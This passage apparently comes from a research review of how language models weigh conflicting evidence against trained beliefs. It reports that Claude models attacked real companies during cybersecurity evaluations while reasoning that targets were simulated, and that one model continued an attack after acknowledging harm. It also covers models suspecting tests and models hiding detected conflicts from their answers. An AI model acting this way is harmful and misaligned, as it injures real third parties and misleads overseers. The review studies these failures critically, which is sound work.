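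How often a model falls back on memory also depends heavily on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the familiar answer for 84.5 percent of altered counting pictures but only 14.5 percent of altered industrial ones. What models notice may vary similarly when the evidence isn't a picture. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, reports that three small open models differed in whether they treated the same rare software failure as unusual.

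### Results that agents collect and don't use

AI agents that do scientific work leave records of their reasoning and actions, so researchers can see what an agent does with a result. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, on tasks that included simulating molecules, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying unknown compounds. In 68 percent of the records they analyzed, the agent obtained results that it didn't use.

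The 68 percent comes from 626 of these runs, all in a format where the agent writes out its reasoning before each action. In a first pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled steps in the records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers. In a second pass, it linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then searched the linked records for patterns, counting a result as unused if it had no link to any later step. In 26 percent of the records, the agent replaced a hypothesis after evidence against it, and in 71 percent it never revised a belief.

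In one record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated the signals this ester would produce in a measuring instrument. One signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but from three in the real measurement. The model wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and explained that simulations can contain errors, although it had just used this one to rule the ester out. In 23 percent of this model's records, the researchers found contradictions that it never resolved.

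The 68 percent figure is the share of records with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignore. An agent that runs more tests therefore has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, left at least one result unused in 81 percent of its records. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did so in 35 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41 percent of its records, compared with 13 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

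The labeling probably raised the figure as well, because the labeling model had instructions to leave out any link it was uncertain about, and each missing link can make a result look unused. Three experts reviewed the labels and links in 25 records and agreed with 95.7 percent of them. This agreement is better evidence that the added links were correct than that few links were missed.

Agents left a result unused most often in routine procedures such as running a simulation (82 percent of records), where they may have had no belief for the result to contradict. The share was 60 percent in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. The 26 percent figure for belief revision is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise.

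The models are also old. The third model is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025. The records are good evidence that agents can contradict their own findings without resolving the conflict, but the percentages may not apply to current agents.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

Changing the evidence tests more directly whether an answer depends on it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice biology questions. Each question came with data on many individual cells, including how active each gene was in each cell. The researchers made altered copies of the data. In some, they only shuffled the cells and genes, which left the evidence intact. In others, they removed the evidence for the correct answer or reversed it so that it supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen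 in advance to confirm that each change worked as intended.

Agents built on five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then analyzed the data without web access. The Claude agents answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 percent with no data, so a correct answer was weak evidence that an agent had used the data.

Zhang and Li therefore calculated *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA), which gives credit for a correct answer only if the agent also responds properly to both changes:

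EGA = P[*a*(original) = *k* and (*a*(removed) ≠ *a*(original) or *flag*(removed)) and *a*(reversed) = *k*′]

P is the share of cases that meet all the conditions, and *a* is the agent's answer to each version of the data. *k* is the correct answer for the original data, and *k*′ is the answer the reversed data support. *Flag* means the agent reports that the data don't support an answer.

Suppose an agent receives the Nordhavn Museum's staff list and has to name the director. To get credit, it must answer "Lind" when the list names her as director. When the director's entry is missing, it must change its answer or report the gap. When the list names Reyes instead, it must answer "Reyes."

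The Claude agents' evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest at 56 percent, despite being the least accurate of the six agents on the original data. Claude Sonnet 5, which answered every original question correctly, scored lowest at 31 percent. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer but didn't report that the evidence was missing. Under a stricter score that required agents to report missing evidence, every agent scored between 17 and 28 percent.

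One question asked which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer was PECAM1. With PECAM1 deleted from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left." This answer got full marks under the benchmark's usual scoring. Another version swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. In 11 of 16 runs on that version, the answer was still PECAM1.

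Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting," and it was common. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in 35 percent of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84 percent of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. The 35 percent probably understates how often they noticed. For example, it excludes Opus 5.5's run on PECAM1 because the agent rated the data as giving "partial support." Agents claimed full support from the data in only 16 percent of all runs with missing evidence.

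This was partly because the multiple-choice format gave the agents no way to say they couldn't tell. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57 percent of runs with missing evidence and never with the original data. Their score for sticking to the original answer fell from 77 to 31 percent.

Reversed evidence is a harder test of whether an agent follows the data, because it supports one of the available answers. The Claude agents followed it in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. In most of the runs where they kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. But the agents also had to rate how well the data supported their answer, and they claimed full support in only 13 percent of these runs, compared with 84 percent of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence. The agents apparently detected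 a problem but often left it out of their explanations.

### Hiding the names of the genes

The agents might have kept their original answers because they couldn't analyze the data properly. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, both in the data and in the text. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene does. The table gives the results for the Claude agents.

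| | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Score for the original answer after its evidence was removed | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Once codes replaced the gene names and the agents could no longer recognize the genes, they followed reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, which shows that they could analyze it. The GPT agents changed in the same way. This is strong evidence that what the models had learned competed with the data, although the codes also removed other clues that names provide.

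If learned answers were the whole explanation, we would expect the Claude agents to follow reversed evidence less often in runs where they had answered correctly without data. Across all 18 questions, they instead followed it in 62 percent of those runs and 57 percent of the others. But the questions differed in many other ways, while the test with codes changed little besides the names, so that test deserves more weight.

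Codes helped less when the evidence was missing. The agents checked the three genes that were still in the data, found that none fit, and chose the fourth by elimination. Elimination is sensible on a multiple-choice exam, but it doesn't show that the data support the fourth gene.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

The agents that kept PECAM1 may well have given the best answer, by the same reasoning that supported keeping Lind after one contradicting page. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a single file that disagrees is more likely to contain an error than to overturn this knowledge. The file was in fact wrong, because the researchers had tampered with it. The question also asked which gene had been used to identify the cells, which someone could fairly read as a question about published work.

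But this defense explains only some of the agents' behavior. Some reversals, such as those that changed which cell type was more common in a sample, didn't contradict established biology. The agents followed these in 67 percent of runs, only slightly more than the 61 percent for all reversals. Also, an agent that distrusts the data for a good reason should be able to state it, but most agents that kept the original answer didn't mention a conflict.

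The defense holds only if the agent reports which answer the data support, explains why it thinks the data are wrong, and makes clear that its own answer comes from prior knowledge. It should also look for signs of the error it suspects. In the PECAM1 case, the values for PECAM1 and PAX7 were swapped, so each gene showed the other's pattern. An agent that knew both genes' usual patterns and noticed the swap would have good evidence of a labeling mistake.

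Claude Sonnet 5 came close to this standard on a question about RHO, a gene that is normally active in the eye's rod cells. In the reversed data, RHO was far more active in cone cells. The model reported this, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated," and answered "rods" based on what it called known biology. It rejected the evidence, but it reported the conflict, so a reader would know what to check.

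Zhang and Li object that the agent questioned only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. That is a fair concern, but one run can't settle it. We would need to know whether the agent also questions odd values that support what it already believes.

Evidence-grounded accuracy counts this kind of open rejection as an error because the correct answer must follow the reversed data, so the 41 percent figure is somewhat harsh. But the Claude agents kept the original answer in 30 percent of runs with reversed evidence and mentioned a conflict in fewer than half of those, so open rejection occurred in fewer than 15 percent of all runs with reversed evidence.

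### Judges that override the reference answer

The defense is weaker when the instructions specify which source to use. A language-model judge, like GPT-4o in the toothache example, only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Its beliefs about the question should not affect that decision.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers given to 13 AI judges with wrong ones. For each wrong reference, a judge graded an answer that matched it, which it should have accepted, and the true answer, which it should have rejected. On science questions where the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. A judge that graded purely from memory would score close to zero, and one that rejected everything would score 50. Across the judges, accuracy fell most on answers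 that matched the wrong reference, so judges often rejected answers that agreed with the reference they were given.

The judges' beliefs seem to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that the judge believed, accuracy barely changed. The judges also had more trouble with facts that never change than with facts that change quickly, which suggests that they followed the reference more readily when their knowledge was less certain.

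Firmer instructions to follow the reference helped GPT-4o only partly, cutting its loss on the random science answers from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, although reasoning helped when the wrong reference was plausible. Writing out its reasoning apparently gave the model more opportunity to use what it had learned in training.

GPT-5 lost no more than about 3 points on any of the four sets of questions, so models don't inevitably override the reference. Within the same family, larger models were sometimes more vulnerable than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost at most 14 points, while the ordinary version lost up to 49.

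Zhang and Li found a different problem when they used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge the biology agents. They gave the judge the original correct answer, which agreed with established biology, and a record of each agent's analysis, but didn't tell it that they might have changed the data. Evidence against the original answer appeared only in the agent's analysis. The judge had only a 12 percent chance of scoring an agent that followed reversed evidence above one that hadn't. The chance rose to 83 percent when the researchers told the judge that matching the original answer wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer.

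## Why do models call true evidence fake, fictional or a test?

A model that notices the page about Tomas Reyes can still keep its belief in Lind by rejecting the page as a forgery, setting it aside as fiction or an exercise, or reinterpreting it. In 2025 and 2026, leading models did all three with genuine evidence.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool, so it could learn about 2025 only from what he showed it. He described the conversation on X, and the fullest news account is a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished.

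| What Karpathy did | How Gemini 3 replied | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Told it the date | Accused him of trying to trick it | Rejection |
| Showed it news articles, images and search results | Called them AI-generated fakes | Rejection |
| Kept showing it more | Described "dead giveaways" in the images | Rejection, with specific reasons |
| Turned on the search tool | Confirmed the headlines, accepted the date and apologized | Theory change |

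Some of this caution is defensible. Anyone can type a false date, and image generators can produce a convincing newspaper page. All the material also came through Karpathy, so if he was a hoaxer, extra articles from him added no evidence, just like the manipulator's extra pages about Reyes. The model had good reason to trust the results of its own searches more, because Karpathy didn't control them.

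The giveaways the model cited are harder to defend, because the material was genuine and contained no signs of forgery. The model had apparently classified the images as fake first and then picked out details to fit. Researchers could check for this by mixing in genuine articles from 2023 and asking the model which ones are forged. If it found giveaways only in articles dated after its training cutoff, it would be classifying them by date.

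Gemini 3's biggest mistake was assuming that its training cutoff was the present, although people use models long after their cutoffs. Its data ended in 2024 and Google released it in November 2025, so the public could not have used it in 2024. Even if it had ignored Karpathy's articles, it should have given at most a 2 percent chance that the year was still 2024.

This is one user's account of one conversation. Karpathy also suspected that he was using an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If that prompt contained an old date, the model's doubt was more reasonable.

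### Fiction in the reasoning, fact in the answer

Even with search turned on, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated current information as fictional or simulated. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from the model's reasoning about ordinary news questions. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the search results, which were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, as signs of "alternate reality or satire." On a question about the best language models, it took real ones such as GPT-5.2 to be hypothetical. On a question about the vice president, it judged the results "almost certainly simulated" and suspected a test, then planned to answer as if they were real. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of wasted effort.

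If we saw only Gemini 3's answers, we would classify them as theory change. Its reasoning looks more like exclusion when it treats the search results as describing an imaginary world, and closer to rejection when it suspects that someone faked them. The reasoning and the answer can differ because the model has to decide both what is true and what the user wants to hear. A reader can answer questions about Hamlet correctly without believing that he existed, and Gemini 3 seems to have answered questions about 2026 in much the same way.

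This does little harm when the answer only has to repeat the search results, but it matters more when the model has to add something. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini 3 considered whether the user wanted predictions and planned to "search and extrapolate." If it had listed an extrapolated event among real ones, the user would have read it as news. A model that thinks Reyes belongs to a fictional 2026 may name him correctly but write a letter to him carelessly.

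Users may not be able to tell that a model has mistaken true evidence for fiction. In November 2025, a newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, Gemini treated the piece as a "purely fictional scenario," but its suggested edits gave no hint of this. She found out only because Google displays a summary of the reasoning. Such summaries are imperfect evidence, since even a model's full written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer.

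### Two versions of the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a related split without relying on written reasoning. They measured a model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to have the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there" and see which verb it favored. The first year in which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. In models that had gone through the later stages of training, both measures came within a year of the end of the training data.

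The researchers then stated a different current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked what year it was, a small model they had trained to use such prompts gave the stated year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested always gave the stated year, but its tenses matched only 53.3 percent of the time, and every other model did worse on tenses.

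So a model can state that the year is 2026 and still write about 2026 in the future tense. This may partly explain Gemini 3's reasoning, but the evidence is only suggestive. The models tested were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, and many of the years were far from the real one. Preferring "will" after a date is also very different from calling a news report satire.

The experiments give stronger evidence of where the stated year comes from. When van Adrichem and colleagues added a fixed number, such as 200, to every year in the examples used for later training, the year the model stated moved by almost exactly that number. The model apparently learned the date from those examples and did not allow for the time between training and use.

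### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review later examined the results in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), which quotes ChatGPT's reply, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also blamed "sensational headlines," while Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong.

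The chatbots in these replies rejected the capture, but the only evidence they had been given was a question that took it for granted. People often ask about things that never happened, and a model that accepted every premise would be easy to mislead. But the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a training cutoff in September 2024, so it had no information from training about whether the capture happened in January 2026. It could have answered that it knew of no capture up to its cutoff and would need to search for anything later.

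WIRED called the wrong answers expected behavior for models with old training data, but CJR blamed the software that determines whether a question needs a search. When CJR put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, the chatbot this time searched the web and answered correctly, and the developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity's spokesperson gave WIRED a related explanation, that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

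CJR's explanation is plausible, though one retest after two days of heavy news coverage can't show what went wrong the first time. The explanation also doesn't account for the tone of the replies. A chatbot that hasn't searched can reply that its information is old without suggesting that the user has fallen for misinformation.

A personal blog post, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, describes a similar exchange on April 22, 2026. ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, almost four months after Zohran Mamdani took office. Anecdotes like this show that the problem continued but not how common it was.

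In controlled tests, models are more likely to accept false claims about recent events than to reject true ones. *FutureBench* (2026) asked models about events after their training cutoffs. Without help, they answered correctly at most 10 percent of the time. When shown a passage containing a false answer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave that answer more than 91 percent of the time. These models would probably accept a museum page about a new director. Models may be more likely to deny a claim when it is startling or when they have only the user's word for it.

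### Real systems taken for an exercise

The mistake can do more damage when a model is taking actions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that Claude models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

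The models explained the real systems they found in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 first noted that if the internet were real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay." It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, which is reinterpretation. An internal research model decided it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realized that its target was real and stopped, which is theory change.

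The prompt gave Mythos 5 good reason to assume at first that everything was simulated, and practice networks often contain realistic details. But Mythos 5 was wrong to treat the date "2026" as evidence of a simulation. A real computer nearly always shows the current date, which a model should expect to be later than its cutoff, while a staged computer could show any date. If anything, seeing "2026" slightly favored the real internet.

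The replica theory has a different flaw. A perfect copy of the internet would look just like the real one, so nothing the model saw could count against the theory. Its probability stays where it started, which should be very low because such a copy would be so hard to build.

Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had shown individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to see the results as signs of a real system. The researchers also edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm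 more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI found a similar gap after Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer whom it had described as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. The researchers edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

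The researchers also identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI because the project included instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human developers use these assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments favored concluding that the developer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes have favored the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

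Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which the model favors conclusions that would let it finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, but it is much better than the Gemini anecdotes because they changed what the model knew and watched what it did. The evidence comes only from cybersecurity challenges, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

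Unlike Gemini 3, which doubted the search results in its reasoning but used them in its answers, Mythos 5 accepted the evidence when someone asked about it but disregarded it when acting. A question-and-answer test would not have revealed the problem in either model.

A model that can't tell whether its targets are real should generally act as if they are, because it may harm real people if it wrongly treats them as simulated, while the opposite mistake only means failing an exercise. Even a model that is 90 percent sure it is in a simulation should not attack if attacking real people would be more than nine times as bad as failing an exercise.

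### How often models suspect a test

This kind of suspicion seems to be rare in ordinary chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were real ChatGPT exchanges with the model or evaluations. The copies mistook 5.38 percent of the real conversations for evaluations and recognized at least 98.9 percent of the evaluations. Many of the mistakes involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities, which do resemble tests.

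GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 0.018 percent of the real conversations, or about one in 5,600. However, this figure doesn't cover reasoning that treats news as satire or fiction. Williams and colleagues also left out conversations with attached files, a common way of giving a model new evidence.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports much more suspicion. Models estimated a 15 to 55 percent chance that they were being evaluated, even when the system prompt said they were talking to real users. But they were in an experiment, so their suspicion was justified. When researchers tell models in tests that the users are real, that statement becomes weaker evidence that a conversation is real.

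The same difficulty affects tests of newer models. AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The other models mistakenly described the online services as real more often than they described them as simulated. The test can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would also distrust genuine tool results, because the challenges included none.

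### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Old training data explains why a model gets the date wrong, and the experiments with shifted years directly support this. But old data doesn't explain why a model defends the wrong date by inventing signs of forgery, since many models with equally old data readily accept later information.

Some users suspect that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many artificial tests that it learned to treat real situations as tests. This is plausible but still conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in its own models and found no single root cause. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Adding scenarios designed to teach good behavior reduced the bias. Those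 scenarios are artificial too, so the number of artificial scenarios is probably not the whole explanation.

Another guess is that training models to resist planted text also makes them distrust true text. Nobody has shown that this happened to Gemini 3, but *FutureBench* shows that asking a model to be cautious can make it less accurate. When researchers told Claude 3.7 to verify the passages it received, it adopted fewer false answers, but its accuracy on true passages fell from 71.6 to 56.0 percent, largely because it declined to answer more often. The same instruction increased o4-mini's rate of adopting false answers by 13.7 percentage points. However, the experiment tested a prompt rather than training, and declining to answer is much milder than calling evidence fake.

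Newer Claude models do better on the cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. In AISI's 100 challenges, Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outside party in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were more likely to suspect an alignment test, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that repeats Karpathy's conversation about the date with current models, so it is unknown how often they still reject a true date.

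## Do models say when they are unsure which source is right?

Gemini 3 called genuine news articles fake when it could have said that it had no way to check them. Two of the eight types of response leave open whether the document is right: professed uncertainty ("I can't tell whether this document is right") and abeyance ("The document seems sound, but I can't reconcile it with what I know").

The difference affects what the user should do next. After the first reply, it makes sense to find out who published the document. After the second, the model already treats the document as reliable, so it is more useful to look for something that reconciles the two names, such as a recent change of director or a second museum with a similar name.

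The experiments below don't separate these two responses. They mostly measure *disclosure*, which here means telling the user about a disagreement, and *abstention*, which means declining to answer. Disclosure and the answer together narrow down the response:

| Answer | Mentions the disagreement | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Lind | Rejection, abeyance or another way of keeping the belief | Looks like ignoring |
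| Reyes | Theory change, with the doubt mentioned | Theory change, or just copying |
| Neither | Professed uncertainty | Unexplained refusal |

### When someone asks about the conflict

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* that a model should notice a conflict, locate it, and give the user both answers. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for 50 words about each of 9,083 subjects. They then changed a name, date or other detail in each text, and tested the model on the original and altered versions.

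Wang and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 whether a text conflicted with what it had learned in training. With a simple prompt, it detected only 14 percent of the conflicts, though it almost never reported one that wasn't there. When prompted to reason step by step, it detected 64 percent. The researchers conclude that models are good at noticing conflicts, but that is true only with the better prompts.

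Locating the conflict was harder. The model had to decide whether the altered detail affected the answer to a particular question. With step-by-step reasoning, it caught 38 percent of the cases where the detail did affect the answer. Showing it a few worked examples raised this to 86 percent, but then only 40 percent of the conflicts it reported were real. Some of the errors may come from the test, since human checkers found a perfectly clear conflict in only 83.5 percent of these items.

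In the final test, the model had to give two answers, one from the text and one from its own knowledge. With a plain prompt, it got both right only 3 percent of the time, and it usually failed because it gave only one answer. With the best prompt, it got both right 57 percent of the time.

### When nobody asks

A user who pastes in the page about Tomas Reyes probably won't ask whether it conflicts with anything. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, would mention a conflict unprompted. The test used exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, another model wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer. One document recommended draining the space around the lungs of a stabbing victim, when the correct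 treatment was to drain fluid from around the heart.

When the models had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences, about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. Most answers followed the false document. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, although Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3.6-27B sometimes mentioned it and followed the document anyway.

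Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so their users would miss these warnings. Claude mentioned the conflict more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

The researchers then embedded the documents in realistic requests. In one version, a user wanted help with personal study notes. In another, the user wanted help with an emergency department's treatment protocol. The models mentioned the conflict about equally often in both, although an error in the protocol could kill someone. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often declined the task.

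The plausibility of the document mattered far more. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25 percent of the most plausible ones. The same five models supplied the plausibility ratings, and the top rating meant that a document agreed with established knowledge. Models may therefore have left those documents unflagged because they noticed no conflict, even though they had answered the questions correctly without the documents. If so, making models more willing to report doubts would not lead them to flag these documents.

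In other cases the model clearly could have reported the conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96 percent of responses. During ordinary tasks, they said the personas were incompatible in 7 percent of responses, hinted at a tension in 43 percent and did not mention a conflict in the other 50 percent. The conflict was between instructions rather than facts, but the experiment shows that a model can recognize a conflict and still leave it out of its reply.

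Models can also leave a conflict out of their explanations. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, AI agents read medical images and then received a false finding. In ten of eleven test groups, none of the agents that adopted the false finding mentioned a disagreement. In the eleventh, 2 of 13 such responses did. In every group, these agents cited the image itself as the reason for the wrong answer in at least two thirds of cases, so a doctor reading the explanation would think that the image and the finding agreed.

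### Contradictions between documents

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on contradictions within the context, using 5,781 samples covering six types of conflict. The museum examples here are invented.

| Type | In the museum example | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A forged page names Reyes and a genuine one names Lind | 61.5% |
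| Inferential | Two pages draw different conclusions from a staff list, and one has misread it | 44.3% |
| Temporal | An old brochure names Lind and a new press release names Reyes | 68.0% |
| Granularity | One page calls Reyes a historian and another a historian of whaling | No single answer |
| Perspective | Two critics disagree about whether Reyes is a good director | No single answer |
| Ambiguity | Two pages describe different people called Tomas Reyes | No single answer |

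For the last three types, the models had to write a summary that used all the evidence. They relied too heavily on the first document. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of ambiguous cases, it accounted for 69 percent of the evidence's measured influence, although there were about three documents on average.

Yet the models' internal activity usually reflected the conflict. Yang and colleagues examined this activity in two open models, and for most types of conflict, a simple classifier could use it to tell conflicting inputs from consistent ones. Given one of each, the classifier gave the conflicting input a higher conflict score more than 85 percent of the time.

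This is evidence that information about a conflict can be present in a model without leading to a good answer. It is weaker evidence that models conceal conflicts they know about. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses. The researchers also scored the summaries for balance, not for whether they mentioned a disagreement, and a summary could rely mostly on the first document while still mentioning that the second disagrees.

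The study is less informative about trained beliefs. When two pages name different directors, the model can find the contradiction by comparing them, but when a single page names Reyes and the model learned "Lind" in training, it has to recall Lind to notice the conflict. The misinformation cases come closest to testing this, because knowledge from training can help identify the false document, but the researchers did not check what each model believed beforehand.

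### Telling a model to report conflicts

Kaiser Sun and Mark Dredze, who worked on *Task Matters*, also tested whether an instruction helps. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues gave AI agents difficult research questions, some of which the underlying model had confidently answered wrong without tools. They then counted how many of the agents' wrong final answers named a specific conflict or alternative, excluding generic statements such as "please verify this".

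In many tests, models without special instructions rarely said when they were unsure which source was right. On one set of web research questions, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was very good at recognizing conflicts and missing facts while it worked, but mentioned none of them in its wrong answers.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions telling them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name what conflicted with what, and report any remaining uncertainty while still giving an answer. On MoNaCo, a benchmark whose questions require many documents, this raised the rate of disclosure in GPT-5's wrong answers from 1.6 to 60.7 percent, and in Claude Code's from 13.9 to 60.8 percent. On the web research questions, however, Claude Code's rate rose only to 3.9 percent.

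With the instruction, GPT-5's accuracy score on MoNaCo fell from 30.1 to 23.2. It fell further, from 50.2 to 37.3, on questions where GPT-5 had not started with a confident wrong belief. The researchers did not test whether the instruction caused these drops, but the second drop is much larger than the original score's margin of error. This suggests that the instruction lowered accuracy even where there was less reason for doubt.

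Sun and colleagues measured disclosure only in wrong answers, so their results don't show how often the instruction added needless doubt to correct ones. Their AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 72 percent of a sample chosen to be difficult, which makes the exact rates uncertain.

### Giving a model a way to abstain

Another approach is to give the model an explicit option to report doubt. Zhang and Li's biology agents often chose "insufficient data" when it was available, and never when the data were sound. Results were more mixed in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which gave four AI judges a code for reporting that a record conflicted with the evidence. On 24 faulty cases, Gemini used it 14 times, Gemma 3 times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. The judges almost never used it on correct answers, so at least for Gemini, the code revealed conflicts with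 few false alarms.

Models sometimes rarely admit ignorance, even when given the option. In *CLEAR* (2026), models could answer medical questions with "I don't know." GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases and GPT-4o in fewer than 3 percent, though adding the option changed which other answers the models chose. GPT-4o abstained far more often in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), on 56.6 percent of questions when it had the option. How often it abstains appears to depend on the questions and the format.

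The question format alone can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as an option raised abstention by an average of 34.5 percentage points on true-or-false questions but made little difference on multiple-choice questions. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect the limits of its knowledge.

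### Does confidence fall when it should?

GPT-4o's confidence in an earlier round predicted which questions it would skip. Abstaining based on confidence works only if a false document lowers the model's confidence along with its accuracy.

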